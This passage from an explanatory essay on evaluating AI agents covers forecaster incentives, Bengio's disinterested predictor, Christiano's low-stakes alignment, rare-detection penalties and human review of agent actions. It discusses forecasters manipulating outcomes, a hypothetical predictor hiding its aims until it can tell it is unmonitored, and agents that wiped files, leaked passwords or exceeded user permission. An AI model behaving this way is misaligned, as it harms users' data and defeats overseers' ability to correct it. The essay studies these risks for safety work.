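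Rewarding a forecaster for success gives it a stake in what happens, and having such a stake is what makes agents hard to judge. If "success" means a lower number in the payment report, the forecaster has the same reason as the agent to prefer plans that corrupt the report.

### Questions that never resolve

The most common question that never gets an answer is what would have happened under a rejected plan. Others include whether a change slowly made customers less trusting and what a policy will have done by 2080. Evaluators can still partly test forecasts on these questions by comparing different forecasters' answers.

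*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) does this where at least the chosen action has a result. It subtracts a rival's score from each forecaster's own, so one's gain is the other's loss. In the example with plans A and B, steering the evaluator to the predictable plan B would no longer help a forecaster, because the rival's prediction error would fall as well. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to influence outcomes through their forecasts, even where doing so would have made the outcomes easier to predict. The method also removed this behavior from a model that already had it, faster and more fully than taking away the incentive did.

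The method depends on a rival forecaster with better information. If both forecasters are copies of one model that has no information about slow banks, both forecast 5%, neither beats the other, and the evaluator sees two matching forecasts that look independent.

When no result will ever arrive, evaluators can ask people to predict each other's answers, which economists call *peer prediction*. Riley (2015), in *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds*, studies such rules for yes-or-no questions where a biased majority may be wrong. Suppose six of ten reviewers call a change safe and four call it unsafe, but the reviewers had expected nine in ten to call it safe. "Unsafe" is much more common than expected, which suggests that some reviewers know something the others don't. Choosing the answer that is more common than expected can correct a mistaken majority, though Riley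 also shows that in some cases peer prediction can't beat a simple vote. It would also fail easily with AI forecasters that share their training, because they can predict each other well without knowing anything about the world.

The remaining test is consistency. If a forecaster gives double charges a 5% chance of happening this month and a 2% chance of happening this year, at least one number is wrong. Anyone could profit by selling the forecaster a $1 bet on this month for 5 cents and buying a $1 bet on this year for 2 cents. That earns 3 cents immediately, and the second bet pays out whenever the first does. An evaluator can run thousands of such checks without waiting for any result.

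A forecaster can pass consistency checks by giving every harm a probability of zero. The checks are more useful when they tie a question that can't be answered yet to many that can. For example, a forecast about whether customers will be charged twice has to fit with the bank's published reply times, the two-second limit in the code and the shop's sales figures. A forecaster who accepts those three can't consistently call double charges impossible.

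### Forecasts that change what they predict

Some forecasts alter the outcome when people read them. Suppose a shop publishes the chance that a popular shoe will sell out. If the forecast is above 50%, customers rush to buy and the chance becomes 95%. Otherwise it is 20%. Both 20% and 95% are then correct if published. The 95% forecast has a lower expected Brier loss, 0.05 against 0.16, so training on published forecasts would teach the forecaster to cause the rush.

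Warnings have the opposite problem, since acting on one can make it wrong. Suppose engineers repair any change whose forecast chance of harm is above 50%. An unrepaired change does harm 80% of the time and a repaired one 10%. No published forecast can be right, because any forecast above 50% lowers the chance to 10% and any other leaves it at 80%. A warning of 80% has an expected squared error of 0.58, while a forecast of 50%, which triggers no repair, has one of 0.25. An evaluator who acts on good warnings and then scores them by results will train the forecaster to stop giving them.

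The evaluator can instead ask for the chance of harm if nobody repairs the change. Then 80% is the right answer, but the engineers do repair the change, so nobody can check the forecast. Conditional questions avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, but they have the same problem as forecasts about rejected plans.

Another idea is the *counterfactual oracle*, a system that predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. It has no reason to manipulate its readers, because it describes a world in which it has none. A commenter under *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, an essay on the dangers of systems built only to predict, objected that a missing forecast can itself affect people. Those who expected one may behave unusually, and the prediction will then describe that behaviour.

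### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In each of these cases, the forecaster's reward depended on events that its forecasts influenced. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing that connection from training. "Disinterested" means having no stake in the result. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build such a predictor, which the group calls Scientist AI.

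Their predictor would answer questions of the form "how likely is $y$, given $x$?" It would learn from a fixed set of data to estimate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach from that data and a neutral starting point. No part of training may reward, punish or select a version of the predictor because of what its answers would cause. Developers may not choose between two saved versions by checking which one forecast better after release, but they can add records of what happens after release to the data for a later predictor.

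The preparation of the data matters as much as the reward. The predictor receives measurements, proofs and program outputs as facts. It receives almost everything else as a claim with a source and date, and has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This addresses a weakness of simulated results, where an agent could influence the world model by how it described its own code change. If the agent wrote a comment calling the retry rule safe, this predictor would receive it as "the agent wrote that the rule is safe", which is evidence about the agent as well as the rule.

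Bengio and colleagues use a small example to show how a predictor with a stake in the outcome could behave. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the system forecasts the chance that it will move up. Any forecast from 25% to 75% becomes the actual chance, so it is always correct. A predictor could drive the number to 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above, and its forecasts would show no error under any scoring rule.

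Their formal condition, *consequence-invariance*, rules this out by symmetry. Up and down are interchangeable in the example, so a predictor with no preference between them should treat mirror-image positions in mirror-image ways:

$$Q(\text{up} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{up} \mid -z)$$

Here $Q$ is the predictor's forecast and $z$ is the current position. A predictor steering towards 10 forecasts 75% at both 5 and −5, which breaks the condition. The researchers acknowledge that a predictor steering towards 0 satisfies it, because 0 is its own mirror image. They impose the condition on the training process because an unfinished predictor will make lopsided errors, and they admit that the condition is hard to test from outside.

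### The guardrail and the theorem

The predictor doesn't act. Ordinary software around it decides what to release, and uses the predictor's own forecasts as a guardrail. For each answer or proposed action, it asks how likely some specified harm $H$ is with the release and without it, and withholds the release if

$$\ln\frac{P(H \mid \text{release})}{1-P(H \mid \text{release})} - \ln\frac{P(H \mid \text{withhold})}{1-P(H \mid \text{withhold})} \ge \alpha$$

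The designers choose which harm to guard against and set the threshold $\alpha$. The threshold is measured in log-odds, a scale that is sensitive to changes in small risks. With $\alpha = 1$, the guardrail would stop a release that raises the risk from 1% to 3%, a log-odds difference of 1.12. It would allow one that raises the risk from 20% to 30%, a difference of 0.54, although that release adds five times as much expected harm.

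When several forecasts would each come true if released, as with the shoes, the software picks one by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm, and the predictor plays no part in the choice.

The safety theorem concerns the risk that training might nevertheless produce a predictor that hides danger. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set limit. They sort all possible predictors into bands with about the same training loss, and prove that at every step of training

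$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can raise that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

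The proof takes a few lines, and the result depends on whether $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm usually needs many errors that fit together. In their example, a chatbot could gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged perhaps 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because no signal in training points towards dangerous predictors.

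They call the chatbot figure illustrative, and it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the mistakes are independent. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. If one predictor in a hundred had learned this, the share would be 1%. Nobody can calculate either quantity for a real system. Researchers could disprove a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but the group says failing to find them would not prove the claim.

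Even with a perfect predictor, the theorem doesn't show that the guardrail would be adequate. The wider safety argument assumes this separately. Many small risks can each stay below the guardrail's threshold and still add up. Suppose a harm starts with a chance of one in 10,000 and each of 100 releases raises its log-odds by 0.1. If the increases add, the chance ends at 69%, though each increase is far below a threshold of 1. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check that the guardrail is adequate for each use, for example by setting a fixed limit on total risk for the whole deployment.

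### Objections to the disinterested predictor

The most fundamental objection is that a predictor may acquire aims that nobody rewarded. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that a capable predictor constantly decides which information to use and how to allocate its computation, and that training shapes these decisions to serve accuracy. If it later becomes able to obtain more computing power or influence the people who read its answers, using those abilities to improve accuracy would be a natural extension of what it already does. Training it only on past data might not prevent this, because a sufficiently capable system could work out how to influence the world without having practised.

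A commenter replied that training would remove the tendency to scheme before a system became good at it. A half-capable schemer would sometimes misjudge whether it was still in training and give a worse forecast in order to steer something, and training would then weaken whatever had produced the scheme. The essayist answered that the system would behave exactly like a harmless one until it was clever enough to tell whether it was in training. The commenter thought a system was more likely to learn not to plan at all than to plan and hide it. Bengio and colleagues take a similar view in their theorem, which covers hidden aims of any origin, provided that systems with such aims are rare. Nobody has measured how rare they are, and the essayist claimed much less certainty than a theorem would give.

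In the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the group's 2025 paper on the design, a critic doubted that a strong predictor could be unaware of its own situation, since it would probably form hypotheses about itself. The critic added that something like a lasting goal could arise wherever the predictor's model of the world was wrong. The 2026 version no longer relies on the predictor being unaware of its situation. The predictor must now forecast the effects of its own answers, and the design is meant to keep those effects from ever feeding back into its training.

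*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which is also about the earlier version, argues that nobody can learn causes from observation alone, so a predictor that never acts will always lag behind one that experiments. This matters to an evaluator, who wants to know what an action will cause. A commenter pointed out that causes come before their effects and that people's ordinary statements about causes are usually right, which gives a predictor a good deal to start from. Its data can also include other people's experiments. The objection is stronger for new kinds of action that nobody has tested.

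The same essay warns that an answer can be dangerous even if the system giving it has no goals. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the predictor might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent. The guardrail should help, because it checks the effects of releasing each answer. But anyone who asks the predictor to rate a list of actions and then carries out the top-rated one has built an agent around it, and the group leaves the safety of such agents to later work. The group also doesn't address misuse of an honest predictor or attacks through misleading questions.

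The design is still a set of requirements, with no working method for preparing the data. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that monitors other companies' AI systems and blocks actions it rates as too risky.

Such a guardrail could still let the retry rule through. The theorem doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, and it measures danger by what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the data, which may differ from the truth. If the data don't include the bank's documentation, the predictor might give double charges a 2% chance under the old code and a 5% chance under the short rule, a log-odds difference of 0.95, which is just below a threshold of 1. With the documentation, the estimate for the short rule would be 90% and the difference would be 6.1.

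## When late discovery is good enough

Suppose nobody foresees that the retry rule will charge customers twice, and it goes live. Complaints arrive at the end of the month, and the shop refunds the money and restores the old code. It loses some bank fees, some staff time and perhaps a few customers. If the agent had instead deleted the only copy of the customer records, the shop might have noticed within a minute but still been unable to recover them.

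The *stakes* of an action are the losses that build up before anyone corrects it, leaving out whatever the correction restores. For an action that an agent repeats many times, they are roughly

$$n\,p\,(D+R)\,c$$

where $n$ is the number of actions per day, $p$ the share that do harm, $D$ the number of days until somebody finds the harm, $R$ the number of days the repair takes, and $c$ what each harmful action still costs after the correction. Suppose the rule handles 10,000 payments a day and charges one customer in 1,000 twice, and the shop needs 30 days to notice and one more to restore the old code. That makes 310 double charges. If each costs $15 in fees and staff time after the refund, the shop loses $4,650. For the deleted records, $D$ hardly matters, because $c$ may be the whole business.

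### The low-stakes argument

In *Low Stakes Alignment*, Christiano (2021) describes when correcting mistakes afterwards is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of a system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This excludes situations where a system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

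Given that premise, developers don't have to anticipate difficult cases. They can judge the decisions that come up and keep retraining the system on them. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly until it learns from the new cases, but the total harm is small because each bad decision does little harm and the bad period is short. The developers still need a reward that scores recent decisions correctly, and Christiano wanted to work on that problem separately from preventing catastrophes.

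The mathematics shows why small losses are all that matter. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the future if the system chooses $y$ at step $t$ and behaves ideally from then on. Let $y_t$ be its actual choice and $y_t^*$ the ideal one. Behaving ideally after step $t$ includes choosing ideally at step $t+1$, so $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*) = U_t(y_t)$. If we add up the losses at each step, the middle terms cancel:

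$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big] = U_0(y_0^*) - U_T(y_T)$$

The right side is the total shortfall against a system that behaved ideally throughout, so developers can reduce it by training on each decision separately. If one decision can change the outcome by at most $\rho$, and the system makes $k$ decisions before it has learned from any given one, Christiano's goal is a total loss of at most about

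$$\rho\,k\sqrt{T}$$

The average loss per decision is then $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks the longer the system runs. Learning theory guarantees such a bound only for a simple class of problems that doesn't include neural networks, but Christiano expected networks to behave similarly and knew of no experiments that suggested otherwise.

The proof assumes that somebody can compute $U_t$, which includes every later effect of a decision. Christiano conceded that nobody can, because the best choice may depend on facts that give no feedback for years. He settled for a system that does as well as an ideal one according to reasonable expectations. Whoever forms those expectations still has to judge the delayed consequences. If reviewers keep approving short retry rules, weekly retraining will produce more of them. Correction starts only when somebody notices the refunds and traces them to the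 rule, so $k$ must include every decision made until then.

Christiano also warned that low stakes don't make a situation safe. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of small steps. AI could still do enormous damage there, "in a thousand tiny pieces", if people couldn't understand the pieces. In a comment on *Low Stakes Alignment*, one reader thought existing techniques were already good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved. That may be right for mistakes that users notice and report, but retraining can't remove a harm that no evaluator scores.

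### Delay, scale and copies

If a model makes 10,000 decisions a day and a harm takes 30 days to come to light, the model makes 300,000 decisions before the first correction. With $k = 300{,}000$, Christiano's bound falls below the worst possible loss, $\rho T$, only after $k^2$, or 90 billion, decisions, which would take the model almost 25,000 years.

The results on late feedback give a better figure because the loss grows only with the square root of the delay. If the total loss is about $\rho\sqrt{kT}$, the average loss falls to a tenth of $\rho$ after $100k$ decisions, or about eight years. (Both figures ignore constant factors.) Christiano acknowledged that his bound is meaningful only if $\rho k$, the total damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If a harm takes a month to find, people must be able to tolerate 300,000 times the worst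 effect of a single decision.

The argument is weaker still when the shops use copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistake. Suppose 100 shops each hire their own engineer, and each engineer has a 1% chance of overlooking slow banks. On average one shop gets the faulty rule, and the chance that ten or more get it is less than one in ten million. If all 100 shops instead use copies of one model, which has a 1% chance of overlooking slow banks everywhere, the average is still one shop, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 charge customers twice in the same week. Real copies get different instructions and don't always write the same code, so the actual risk falls between these two cases. But decisions that look small and separate can still fail together, as Microsoft's servers did in November when traffic moved from one to the next.

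### Noticing late and noticing at once

Three changes that Anthropic made to its coding agent, Claude Code, in spring 2026 are an example of a mostly recoverable failure. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company reversed the first change, which reduced how much the agent reasoned by default, after 34 days. It fixed the second after 15 days and reversed the third, which told the agent to keep its messages short, after four.

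The second change was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, so the agent kept losing the reasoning behind its actions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. At first the company couldn't easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. The three changes also affected different users at different times, which made the decline look general and inconsistent.

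Anthropic could restore the agent's old behaviour within days of finding each cause, and it reset customers' usage limits. Customers presumably kept some of the poor code the agent had written in the meantime, so even this harm was only partly reversible.

Quick discovery is little use if the damage can't be undone. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Agents had wiped whole drives, overwritten source code with empty stubs and leaked passwords. Users noticed immediately in 83% of the reports that showed when they noticed. But in the reports that showed whether users recovered, 23% of users had lost everything affected and another 17% had lost part of it. People are more likely to write about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute, so these figures don't show how often agents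 destroy data.

### Penalties for harm that evaluators rarely catch

When nobody can repair a harm, the evaluator needs the agent to avoid the action in the first place. William Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes one way to do this, a penalty that grows as detection gets rarer. If a forbidden action gains 5 points, which the agent keeps even if caught, and evaluators catch it 1% of the time, its expected reward is $5 - 0.01P$, so the penalty $P$ must exceed 500 to make that reward negative.

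Saunders gives the example of an agent that writes a critical essay using a library too large for the evaluator to search. The evaluator compares the essay with a few books picked at random. Any book the agent copied from could be among them, so copying lowers the agent's expected reward if the penalty is large enough, even though the evaluator almost never detects it.

The method works only if there is some chance of detection. If the reviewers of the retry rule never test it against a slow bank, that chance is zero and no penalty is large enough.

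A large penalty also falls on sound work that the evaluator flags by mistake. Suppose a sound version of the work earns 4 points and evaluators wrongly flag it with probability $f$. The agent prefers it to the forbidden version only if

$$4 - fP > 5 - 0.01P, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad P > \frac{1}{0.01 - f}$$

With $f$ at 0.5%, a penalty just above 200 is enough, and sound work still earns about 3 points on average. The penalty can be lower than 500 because the agent has a good alternative to the forbidden action. Once $f$ is above 0.8%, no penalty makes sound work the best choice. At 0.9%, for example, the penalty must exceed 1,000, and sound work then loses at least 5 points on average, so the agent does best by refusing the job.

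Saunders expected the agent's own uncertainty to cause similar trouble. An agent trying to avoid accidental plagiarism may write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because its essay would be less likely to match an existing book. It will also prefer actions whose faults, if any, would be harder to detect. Both effects weaken if the evaluator adjusts the penalty for the chance of detection, but Saunders admitted that this chance is hard to estimate.

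Learning from such rare penalties is also slow. With a penalty of 600, the forbidden action is worth −1 on average, but the standard deviation of the result is about 60, so it takes about 3,600 attempts for the standard error to fall to the size of the average loss. If the forbidden action is deleting a company's records, that many attempts are acceptable only in a simulation.

### Staged release and rollback

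A *staged release* sends a change to a few users first and to everyone else later, which lowers $n$ in the formula for stakes. Suppose the retry rule handles only 1% of the month's 300,000 payments. The expected number of double charges falls from 300 to three, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 95\%$$

So the shop will probably be able to find the fault at a hundredth of the cost, if it looks for double charges.

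The trial has to include the conditions that cause the harm. A trial from the 5th to the 12th would miss the double charges even if it included every customer, and a trial of ordinary length would have missed the flaw in Microsoft's update. After its three failures, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and *soak periods*, in which a change runs for a set time before wider release. Longer trials delay good changes too, and when an agent's changes overlap during one, the shop needs random assignment to tell their effects apart.

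*Rollback* means restoring things to how they were before a change. It lowers $R$ and $c$, but it usually gets harder as other changes pile up on top. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that makes it easy to roll back an agent's file changes. The agent sees its changes as if they had been made to the original files, but the system stores them separately until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after every command, shows the agent what changed and lets it return to an earlier snapshot. Rollback can't undo reading a password, so by default the system asks the user before a command reads private files.

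Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without the system, and needed the user less often. The protection ends when the user accepts the changes, so someone who accepted the retry rule would still face the double charges. It also doesn't cover effects outside the computer's files, such as a sent email.

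Claude Code's automatic mode also treats reversible and irreversible actions differently, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent can edit files in its project freely because version control lets people review those edits. An AI classifier checks riskier actions before they run. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, usually because it wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

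### Review before steps that nobody can undo

Irreversible steps still need a check beforehand, and laws and company policies often assign it to a person. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, though the EU has postponed those obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's oversight rules suit agents poorly, because developers intend agents to work largely without people.

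There may be few enough irreversible actions for people to review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions looked irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would take 80 irreversible ones, which a person could review in under seven hours at five minutes each. An AI model classified each action separately, so the figure leaves out harm that builds up over many actions.

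But human reviewers often miss dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands during coding tasks. Once per session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Testers rejected only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their approval to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped to 89.6%.

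The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic was using the result to justify a change to its product. Real users approve 97% of such requests, though most of those are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests people think harder about a plan than about a single command. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

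Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much each person used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands without a close look, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

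People judge an agent's requests better when they see what the action would complete. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one example, a user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent had earlier copied raw invoice rows into a file and now asked to send that file to the auditor. An ordinary request for this action would show a permitted recipient and a harmless file name.

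| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| User's instruction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since each version had only 20 reviewers. Reviewers using the best version still let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and that version can show only consequences that follow from recorded events.

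Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision needs. If developers train agents on tired people's approvals, the agents will learn to produce whatever tired people approve. The paper's suggested remedies include breaks, reviewing related actions together, and planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Planted errors would also help with Saunders's penalty, because they measure how often reviewers detect a given kind of fault.
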